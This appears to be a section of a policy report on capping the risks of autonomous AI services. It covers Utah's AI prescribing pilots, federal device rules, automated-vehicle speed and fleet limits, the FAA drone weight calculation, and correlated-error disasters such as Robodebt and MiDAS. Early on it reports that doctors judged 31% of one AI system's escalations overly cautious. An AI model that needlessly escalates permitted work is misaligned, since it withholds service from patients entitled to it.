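In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the remaining 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all recommended renewals as appropriate. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

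Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gave the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second was satisfied | 43 |
| Neither doctor was satisfied | 22 |
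| System escalated and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| System escalated but the doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Working alone, the system would have sent those 22 renewals to a pharmacy. They would not necessarily have hurt anyone, since the doctors wanted more information and may well have approved some once they had it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic analysed the disagreements from roughly the first three months using a published scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

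The review process biased the 97% agreement rate upward. A second doctor looked at a recommended renewal only when the first had doubts, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. A second doctor might have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. For the same reason, these figures can't confirm the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Board, that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. To test that, two doctors would have to review the same random sample independently.

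The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and they based their judgements on information the system had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the system didn't ask the right question, the doctor could easily approve the same bad renewal. The American College of Physicians argued more broadly in a letter to the Medical Board's chair that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently. Utah has started an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate the reported data.

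Even so, the pilot's 91% is a better guide to how the system handles renewals than the figure the state had used before. In April, Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that the Department of Commerce had previously said the system matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. This was probably the 99.2% in Doctronic's proposal, which came from a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, co-written by the company's founders. The 99.2% measured agreement on treatment plans, and the top diagnosis matched in only 81% of the same cases. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing long-term medication.

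Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals instead of escalating them. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Tuning would change the system the doctors had been checking, so the earlier agreement rates might no longer apply. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford who is also on Utah's list of advisers, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted product without the same scrutiny. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she also found meaningful safeguards in the pilot.

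The pilot has so far produced little evidence about benefits. After about three months, the state had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock access, support in several languages and convenience for pharmacists, but it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The state therefore can't yet say whether patients miss fewer doses, which is the main medical reason for the pilot.

### From refills to first prescriptions

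Utah's second prescribing pilot was narrower than its first. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported that the state signed an agreement with Legion Health in early April 2026 to renew a limited set of psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce contrasted Doctronic's broad list with Legion's, which covers only non-controlled maintenance drugs, such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety.

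A shorter list is easier to supervise but not necessarily safer. Depression can get worse between refills, and the state's own memorandum gives the example of a patient on an SSRI who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which matters when deciding whether to continue the drug.

In the autumn, Utah began allowing AI systems to make decisions that no clinician had already made. Nolla Health's system assesses the skin of adults with acne and issues a first prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the system works from photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from preapproved treatment plans. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

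The limits on Nolla are much tighter than those on Doctronic. Nolla may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and may not prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne, organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the treatment.

These restrictions seem sensible for a system that makes its own diagnosis. Doctronic handles a wide range of drugs because it can rely on an earlier clinician's judgement, while Nolla lacks that and handles very few. But limiting the drugs does little to reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis. If a patient's spots are a sign of something more serious, a wrong diagnosis delays treatment, however mild the prescribed cream. This risk is probably small for acne, but it would be larger if Utah applied the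 same approach to moles.

Published accounts of how doctors will review Nolla's prescriptions disagree:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 patients; a doctor approves each prescription | Two independent doctors licensed in Utah approve each prescription |
| 2 | 500 patients; doctors review prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | Weekly review after the fact, once agreement reaches 95% with no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |
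| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10% |

Neither version binds the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which Nolla signed under its corporate name, Magic Health, allows the service only as described in the attached proposal and safety protocol. The differences matter because a patient could use the wrong treatment for several days longer with weekly review than with daily review. The pilot is due to run until 5 October 2027.

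Utah announced two other pilots at about the same time, but neither had begun by early October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for adult women. The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The state's slides for the Medical Board mention about 40 further proposals.

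### Federal limits by intended use

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, and decides how strictly to treat each one mainly by its intended use and the risk of that use. Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, such as bandages, which mostly have to meet general requirements. Class II devices carry moderate risk and usually have to meet additional requirements for their type. Class III includes devices such as pacemakers, whose makers generally have to prove the devices safe and effective before selling them.

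The best-known example of autonomous diagnosis under this system is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. No specialist has to interpret the images first. The FDA put IDx-DR in class II through a route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

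IDx-DR looks for one disease, diabetic retinopathy, in adults already diagnosed with diabetes, and it doesn't prescribe anything. These limits are narrow, but they aren't stakes caps in the same sense as a £10,000 ceiling, because a single missed case could contribute to someone losing their sight. The FDA accepted that possibility after the company had tested the software in a clinical trial, with its intended use already defined. Utah instead reviews a proposal, lets the service open to patients under supervision, and collects much of the evidence while the service is running.

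It is unclear whether Utah's pilots also need the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needs FDA review before launch and, if so, whether it had been reviewed. She also questioned whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe or reserves prescribing for licensed humans. Utah's AI office says its agreements cover only state law and don't interfere with the FDA's authority.

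One long-term model in Utah's slides would have the FDA evaluate an AI system's training and the state then supervise the system through a "digital residency", much as a new doctor works under supervision before practising alone. For now, companies carry the legal risk. Doctronic's agreement with Utah makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs, so the agreement would not be a defence if the FDA decided that the system required prior review.

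## Limits on speed, place, weight and fleet size

Speed and weight limits have a firmer basis than a debt ceiling or a drug list, because physics links speed and weight to injury. A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, and in a crash that energy goes into bending metal or injuring people. Doubling a car's weight doubles the energy, and doubling its speed quadruples it.

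A two-tonne car has about 280 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 60 km/h and about 1,300 at 130 km/h. The ratio, (130/60)² ≈ 4.7, is the same for a car of any mass. With the same braking force, the car also needs 4.7 times the distance to stop at the higher speed, so its sensors have to detect a stationary lorry from much further away. A lower speed limit therefore makes crashes less severe and driving easier. A money cap reliably limits the harm from a mistake but doesn't reliably make the task easier, since a £9,000 dispute can be as hard to decide as a £90,000 one.

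A speed limit caps only the energy the vehicle itself brings to a crash. A lorry doing 90 km/h can still run into the back of an automated car doing 60.

### Who decides where a car may drive itself

An automated car's operational design domain usually covers speed and can specify particular streets and times of day. The manufacturer writes the domain, and in countries that approve vehicles before sale, a government authority then assesses it as part of the manufacturer's safety case. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, for example, set criteria for judging whether a manufacturer has dealt with the relevant traffic scenarios and hazards, and require it to report data from the road afterwards. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve the domain unless the vehicle needs an exemption from safety standards. States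 can add their own limits, as California did in its permits for Cruise and Waymo.

Regulators may use an operational design domain as a stakes cap, but the maker bases it on what the system can handle, not on how much harm a mistake could do. A motorway is fairly easy to drive on because it has no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, yet a crash there involves a lot of energy. A shopping street is harder to drive on, though a crash there involves less energy. A regulator who wants both easy driving and low stakes has few useful roads to choose from.

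The car can easily detect some boundaries of its domain, because it tracks its speed, the time and its position on a map. Fog and heavy rain are harder to detect, because they interfere with the sensors that have to recognise them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had to recall its software over driving in heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

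A car's behaviour at the boundary depends on whether it has a driver. A level 3 system drives itself but relies on a person to take over when prompted. If the person does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, China's mandatory standard of July 2026 requires level 3 systems to be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, presumably so that the car does not have to stop in fast traffic. A robotaxi has no driver, so it has to bring itself to a safe stop, sometimes with advice from remote staff.

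### How a task force arrived at 250 grams

Regulators seldom publish the arithmetic behind a limit. One exception is the 250 g threshold above which hobbyists in the United States must register their drones. The threshold does not restrict what a drone may do, and most of these drones have human pilots, but the calculation shows how a regulator can derive a numerical limit from a possible injury.

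In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened a task force of 25 organisations, including the drone maker DJI, Amazon, Walmart and the Air Line Pilots Association. The task force had three days of meetings to agree on a threshold and design a registration system. The FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) sets out its reasoning.

Citing earlier research, the task force assumed that an object with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits in the head. It then worked out how heavy a falling drone would have to be to carry that much energy.

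The answer depends on how fast the drone falls. In a vacuum, a drone dropped from 500 feet would hit the ground at 54.6 metres per second, and at that speed one weighing only 54 g would carry 80 joules. In air, a falling drone stops accelerating once drag equals its weight:

mg = ½ρSCV²

Here ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), S is the area the drone presents to the air (10 cm by 20 cm, or 0.02 m²), C is its drag coefficient (0.3) and V is its final speed. Combining this with the formula for kinetic energy gives the mass:

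m = √(EρSC/g) = √(80 × 1.225 × 0.02 × 0.3 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 0.245 kg

Such a drone falls at about 57 miles per hour. The task force rounded its weight to 250 g, including anything the drone carries.

Next, the task force estimated how often a drone of this kind would kill someone. It assumed that the drone would fail and fall once every 100 flight hours, over a city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), a fifth of them outdoors and exposed:

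P = 0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour

That is less than one death in 20 million flight hours. The report put the acceptable risk for commercial airlines at around 1 × 10⁻⁹ and the actual risk in general aviation, which includes private flying, at around 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Doubling each assumption in turn shows how much the results depend on it:

| Assumption | Value used | Effect of doubling it |
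|---|---|---|
| Energy of a dangerous blow | 80 joules | Weight threshold rises to about 350 g |
| Drag coefficient | 0.3 | Weight threshold rises to about 350 g |
| Area of the drone | 0.02 m² | Weight threshold rises to about 350 g; risk doubles |
| Flight hours between failures | 100 | Risk halves |
| Population density | 10,000 per square mile | Risk doubles |
| Share of people exposed | 20% | Risk doubles |
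| Chance that a hit kills | 30% | Risk doubles |

The drag coefficient of 0.3 looks low, since it suits a smooth, rounded object better than a tumbling quadcopter. With a coefficient of 1, the same method would give a threshold of about 450 g.

The threshold depends less on the risk estimate than it seems to. It depends mainly on the choice of 80 joules, and so on a judgement that a 30% chance of death is the right cutoff. A drone's weight affects the risk estimate only through the 30% chance that a hit kills. If every hit killed, the risk for a drone of the same size would still be only 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times lower than in general aviation. Some members asked why drones should ever have to be safer than general aviation, and by that standard the formula would have allowed much heavier ones. Even the 250 g drone fails the airline standard.

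The formula also understates the chance of a hit. The size of the person cancels out, which treats people as points, so the drone hits only someone directly under its 0.02 m² footprint. Counting a head 20 cm across would make a hit more than five times as likely. On the other hand, the task force assumed that drones fly over dense crowds of city residents, although the rules prohibited flying over unprotected people.

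The task force left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on them. This concerned the members representing conventional aviation, but others pointed to 25 years of FAA records in which birds averaging four pounds very rarely caused fatal accidents. Some members thought the 250 g threshold was so low that it would cover toys and discourage people from registering anything, while others wanted no exemption. Other countries had adopted or were considering thresholds of 1 or 2 kg.

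All members agreed that the figure was for registration only and that the FAA should not use it to set operating restrictions unless safety required it. Manufacturers have still made it a design target and now sell drones that weigh 249 g.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for the driver on motorways. It was the first binding international regulation on level 3 automation and came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations. It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, which in practice confined them to traffic jams, because a car travelling at that speed on a clear motorway would be a hazard to traffic behind it.

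Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the regulation came into force, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. No car could yet have been driving with an approval under it. Experts from 11 other delegations, including China, France and the UK, were "rather supportive". The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022, and it took effect in January 2023.

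Driving Vision News reported that the amendment built on "the experience in various countries" since 2020. That experience must have been limited, because the regulation had been in force for only 17 months when the forum voted. The minutes of the expert group's May 2022 meeting, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), concern lane changes above 60 km/h, swerving across lane markings to avoid a crash, data recording and test procedures. They mention no crash rates, distances driven or numbers of cars in use.

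Regulators instead relied on technical requirements. The amendment that raised the limit also added provisions on changing lanes, minimal risk manoeuvres, responding to emergency vehicles and recording more data. The recorder logs when the system is active and when it starts a lane change, according to Future Transport News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. In September 2022 the UN experts agreed that one of the recorder's primary purposes was to monitor overall safety performance. Regulators therefore allowed 130 km/h first and would collect much of the evidence about it later.

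There is a case for that order. Waiting for more data from the lower limit might not have helped much, because years of slow driving in traffic jams would have revealed little about whether a car could spot debris in time at 130 km/h. The regulators also kept the restriction on place, so the system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The higher speed multiplied the energy of a possible crash by 4.7 but did not bring the cars closer to pedestrians.

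The UN's newer rules cover far more kinds of driving. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving systems (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). At the same session it adopted UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities can approve automated cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

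These rules combine several requirements instead of depending on a single number such as 60 km/h. The manufacturer must make a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible and monitor its vehicles after they go on sale. The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

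Under this approach, each maker's operational design domain largely determines how fast its cars may drive themselves. Like LawFairy's limits, this should fit each system better than a single number would, but it is harder to check, because judging a safety case takes a team of engineers with access to the maker's data.

### 2,500 vehicles a year

Limits on speed and place don't restrict how many vehicles a company may run. US federal law caps that number only for vehicles that don't meet the ordinary safety standards. Many of those standards were written for vehicles with a human driver, so a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals can have trouble meeting them.

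The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can temporarily exempt a manufacturer from the safety standards it sets. On most grounds, an exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. Robotaxi makers can qualify by showing that their vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The agency therefore accepts that the vehicle is safe enough before granting the exemption, and the cap limits the damage if that judgement is wrong.

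On this basis, Zoox received an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on rear visibility, windscreen wipers and brakes. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA (2026)).

The cap limits how many exempt vehicles each manufacturer can produce per year, but it doesn't limit the industry's total. Zoox could therefore have 5,000 exempt vehicles after two years, and more if NHTSA renews the exemption. The cap doesn't apply to Waymo's current fleet, which doesn't need an exemption. It could constrain Zoox, whose California factory has room to build 10,000 vehicles a year, according to EVwire.

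The cap also does not depend on how dangerous each vehicle is. Zoox's vehicle has a top speed of 75 mph (121 km/h). NHTSA can control speed and location separately, through "operational authorizations" that it attaches to an exemption and updates over time. It adopted this method because fixed conditions for a vehicle's whole life had proved impractical, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). A small, slow deployment in one area may later expand to include "entirely different capabilities". The same 2,500 vehicles could therefore pose a much larger risk in their second year than in their first, with no change to the cap.

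A draft bill from Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise the cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year and let exemptions last five years, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. The article treats this draft as separate from the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which passed a subcommittee by 12 votes to 11. A substitute version of that act has sections on safety requirements, testing and connected-vehicle security, but none specifically on exemptions (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026)). The cap was still 2,500 when NHTSA approved Zoox's application at the end of July.

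Congress may not need to raise the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles, the main federal limit on robotaxi numbers. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). NHTSA is revising other standards in the same way, including those on mirrors. When it finishes, exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. A robotaxi that met the new standards would not need an exemption, so the limit would not apply to it.

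Local governments may want their own limits. A revised bill in the District of Columbia would allow each operator 200 vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). A local cap is better suited to problems such as congestion, which depend on how many vehicles are in one place. Under the federal cap, Zoox could send a whole year's production to a single city unless its operational authorization prevented that.

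### Harm at low speed

A two-tonne car moving at walking pace, about 5 km/h, has roughly 1,900 joules of kinetic energy, 24 times the figure in the drone calculation. A pedestrian it bumps into absorbs only part of that energy and often walks away. But a car can crush or drag someone even at very low speed. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi was pulling over, which is normally sensible after a collision.

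Low speed limits can also put automated vehicles among the people they are most likely to hurt. Slow vehicles are of little use on motorways, so they tend to run on streets with pedestrians, cyclists and children. NHTSA is reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle with no driver on board. It would hit with less energy than a typical car, but a frail person could still die after being knocked down.

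A stationary car has no kinetic energy but can still block a fire engine. Automated cars usually stop when they can't continue, so a cautious operational design domain may make such blockages more common. The harm depends on where the fire engine was going, not on the car's speed or weight.

Regulators have begun to address this through rules on behaviour. UN Regulation 157 has covered responses to emergency vehicles since its 2022 amendment. NHTSA is updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017, and the main topics include emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Zoox's application included an emergency response guide and training material for first responders. In response to recent mishaps, the federal government is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous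 Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Faults shared by a whole fleet are harder to deal with. The drone calculation treats failures as independent, so 1,000 drones in the air would produce about ten falls an hour, scattered across the country. Robotaxis from one company run much the same software, and a situation that makes one malfunction may do the same to all those nearby. In San Francisco, malfunctions during a power outage and traffic jams on 4 July led to public scrutiny of self-driving cars, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

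Other drivers can usually get around one stalled robotaxi, but fifty stalled in the same district during a blackout could keep ambulances out. A cap on fleet size would help, provided the regulator set it for the area in which the cars could all get stuck together. A lower speed limit would not help, because the cars would already have stopped.

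## How small harms add up and who pays for them

A service that makes only small mistakes can still do a lot of harm if it makes enough of them. If it handles n cases, makes an error in each with probability p and causes a loss of s with each error, its expected loss is:

n × p × s

A stakes cap limits only s, the amount at stake in each case. Suppose a debt-recovery service handles 20,000 claims a year and mishandles 1% of them, costing someone £2,000 each time. It will make about 200 errors a year, at a total cost of £400,000. A law firm that took on 20 disputes worth £1 million each, with the same 1% chance of losing each one by mistake, would have an expected loss of £200,000, half as much, even though the stakes in each case are far higher.

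If the regulator lowered the cap until the average error cost £1,000, the expected loss would halve. But it would return to £400,000 if the service then handled twice as many claims. A lower cap might encourage this, because a firm that earns less from each claim needs more claims to cover its costs.

### How bad a bad year could be

The £400,000 is an average over many years. The spread around it depends on whether errors happen separately or together. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two cases, the variance of the total loss is:

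n × p(1 − p) × s² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When ρ is 0, an error in one claim gives no clue about the next. When ρ is 1, every claim goes right or every claim goes wrong. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises quickly between the two:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £400,000 | £28,000 |
| 0.001 | £400,000 | £129,000 |
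| 0.01 | £400,000 | £399,000 |
| 0.1 | £400,000 | £1.26 million |
| 1 | £400,000 | £3.98 million |

With independent errors, the yearly loss would almost always fall between about £315,000 and £485,000, and the firm could budget for it. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is three times the average. Since a loss can't fall below zero, many years would have little or no loss and a few would have very large ones. For example, a service might average £400,000 of losses a year by making no errors in ten years out of eleven, then mishandling 2,200 claims in the eleventh and causing £4.4 million of losses.

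When errors are correlated, growth also stops making a service's total loss easier to predict. If errors are independent and the service grows a hundredfold, its expected loss rises a hundredfold but the standard deviation rises only tenfold, so the total varies less relative to its size. Insurers rely on this when they pool many small risks. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors, the standard deviation also rises about a hundredfold.

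Errors are likely to be correlated when one AI system handles every case. Suppose 200 clerks each handle 100 of the 20,000 claims, and one of them misunderstands the rule on when a debt is too old to pursue. At most 100 claims go wrong, costing £200,000. If a single system has the same misunderstanding, it can affect every claim that raises the point. A language model may word its answers differently each time, but they all depend on the same training, instructions and reference data. An update can also introduce a fault into every case overnight.

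Human errors can also be correlated, since a law firm can give all its clerks the same faulty template. Once someone discovers a fault in software, the firm can correct it everywhere at once and search its records for the affected cases, whereas with 200 clerks it might have to retrain each one and reread their files.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused enormous harm through debts that were mostly small. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on income averaging.

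Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread that income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, and the scheme could demand some of those benefits back.

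*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million. The false debts averaged about A$4,000 for each person accused, and the repayments sought averaged about A$2,000 for each person pursued. A £10,000 cap would have allowed most of these debts.

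The amounts were small only compared with a government budget. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people fell into extreme debt, went without food or died by suicide as a result. A formula that counts each error as a A$2,000 loss leaves out these harms.

The scheme attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero. The Commission reported in July 2023 and found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Final report of the Royal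 Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement, which will pay A$475 million to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had tried to collect from the people it pursued.

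### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had a similar problem with unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) flagged 53,633 cases of suspected fraud and assessed penalties, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The 93% error rate for which MiDAS is best known comes from a state review of only a subset of cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that it applied to cases the computer had decided. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure of 92% from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Appeals are a poor sample for estimating the overall rate, because people who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal.

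The state also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had some part. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff may have prevented some errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start.

In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over longer periods. Staff involved in the cases had not stopped the error, presumably because they accepted the same method. Some of the people cleared may still have committed fraud, because the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't.

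A second shared fault was in the data. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major glitch in importing data into the US$47 million system, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information.

The refunds were modest, averaging roughly US$800 per case in which the agency owed money. Those made up 13% of the 6,872 cases it had reversed by May 2017, and it had paid out US$722,093 in total. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give those accused adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time.

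### What carries over to licensed services

Governments ran Robodebt and MiDAS under their own powers. Neither was a licensed AI service, and no outside regulator had approved them for small cases only. People had also chosen the averaging methods, so the high error rates don't indicate how often a modern AI system would make mistakes.

In both programmes, one bad method affected thousands of people whose individual cases looked minor. A licensed service that misread a court rule or a drug guideline could do the same. Michigan's experience also suggests that human review offers little protection when reviewers share the mistaken assumption built into the system.

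Both faults also lasted a long time. A service handling 20,000 claims a year handles about 385 a week. If a fault costs £2,000 per claim, the loss is about £770,000 after a week and reaches £40 million after a year. Finding faults quickly can therefore reduce losses more than modestly lowering the cap.

Utah has a rule of this kind for its newer pilots, in which AI systems diagnose and treat patients. Companies must report a critical system failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A report immediately pauses autonomous decisions, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. This works well for failures that someone recognises, but a slightly unsuitable prescription is hard to recognise because it looks like an ordinary one, as Robodebt's debts did.

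### When the firm cannot pay

Australia could absorb a bill of A$2.4 billion, but a start-up could not pay even a tiny fraction of that. Shavell, whose work on liability and regulation helps explain the appeal of caps, analysed this "judgment-proof problem", in which a firm can't pay for the harm it causes.

Suppose a firm with £500,000 in assets runs a system that has a one in ten chance each year of a fault that would cost its clients £4 million. The firm could prevent the fault by spending £100,000 a year on testing. Testing is worthwhile for society because it avoids an expected loss of £400,000 a year. But the firm can lose at most £500,000, so testing saves it only £50,000 a year on average. A firm that cared only about money would skip the testing, and its clients would bear most of the risk.

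Such a firm also has too little reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

A stakes cap can help if it keeps losses within what the firm can pay. If a fault could never cost more than £500,000, the firm would bear the full cost of its mistakes and would have a reason to buy any test worth the money. A £10,000 cap achieves this for one mishandled claim, but not for a fault that affects 2,000 claims at £2,000 each, because the cap applies to each claim and the firm owes the total of £4 million.

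Compulsory insurance is the usual answer when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes, since the insurer can pay instead. It also gives firms a reason to be careful, provided the insurer can tell which firms are careless and charge them more. If it can't, insurance may make firms less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm they cause.

### One claim or two thousand

Solicitors in England and Wales offer a good test, because they must already carry insurance on strict terms. The SRA's rules require cover of at least £3 million for any one claim at most firms with limited liability, and £2 million at others. As a licensed company, Garfield.Law would normally need the higher amount. The insurance must also cover defence costs on top of that amount, without limit. The insurer can't refuse to pay on the ground that the firm misled it, and the cover continues for six years after a firm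 closes without a successor.

The rules also forbid an overall limit on what the insurer pays. If 2,000 clients had separate claims of £2,000, the £3 million limit would apply to each claim, and the policy could cover the full £4 million. However, the rules allow insurers to use an aggregation clause to treat some groups of claims as one, and the £3 million limit then applies to the whole group.

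The leading case on this involved two holiday resorts, one in Turkey and one in Morocco. The developers' solicitors held investors' money and were supposed to release it only once there was enough security for each investment. After both projects collapsed, the investors claimed more than £10 million, alleging that the solicitors had released the money too early. The solicitors' insurer, AIG, had a limit of £3 million per claim. The courts had to decide whether there were one, two or 214 claims, according to Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly*.

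In *AIG Europe Limited (Appellant) v Woodman and others (Respondents)* (2017), AIG relied on wording that combines claims from similar acts or omissions "in a series of related matters or transactions". The UK Supreme Court held that the mistakes must be similar and the transactions must also be connected. Without the second requirement, an insurer could combine almost any claims. On the facts then before the court, investors in the same resort had a common project and a common trust, so their claims counted as one. The court kept the claims for the two resorts separate because the resorts had different sites, investors and trusts. AIG's liability would therefore be about £6 million at most.

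This reasoning seems to favour the clients of an AI debt service. Two thousand creditors with different customers and contracts have little in common except the software, so a court would probably not treat their cases as related. But the insurer could cite another part of the clause, which combines all claims arising from "one act or omission". It could argue that installing a faulty update was the one act that caused every loss. A court would then have to decide whether the firm made one mistake when it installed the update or 2,000 mistakes when it sent out the documents.

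The answer would matter a great deal to the clients:

| How the £4 million loss counts | Minimum cover available | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate claims | £4 million | Nothing |
| One claim, £3 million policy | £3 million | £1 million |
| One claim, £2 million policy | £2 million | £2 million |

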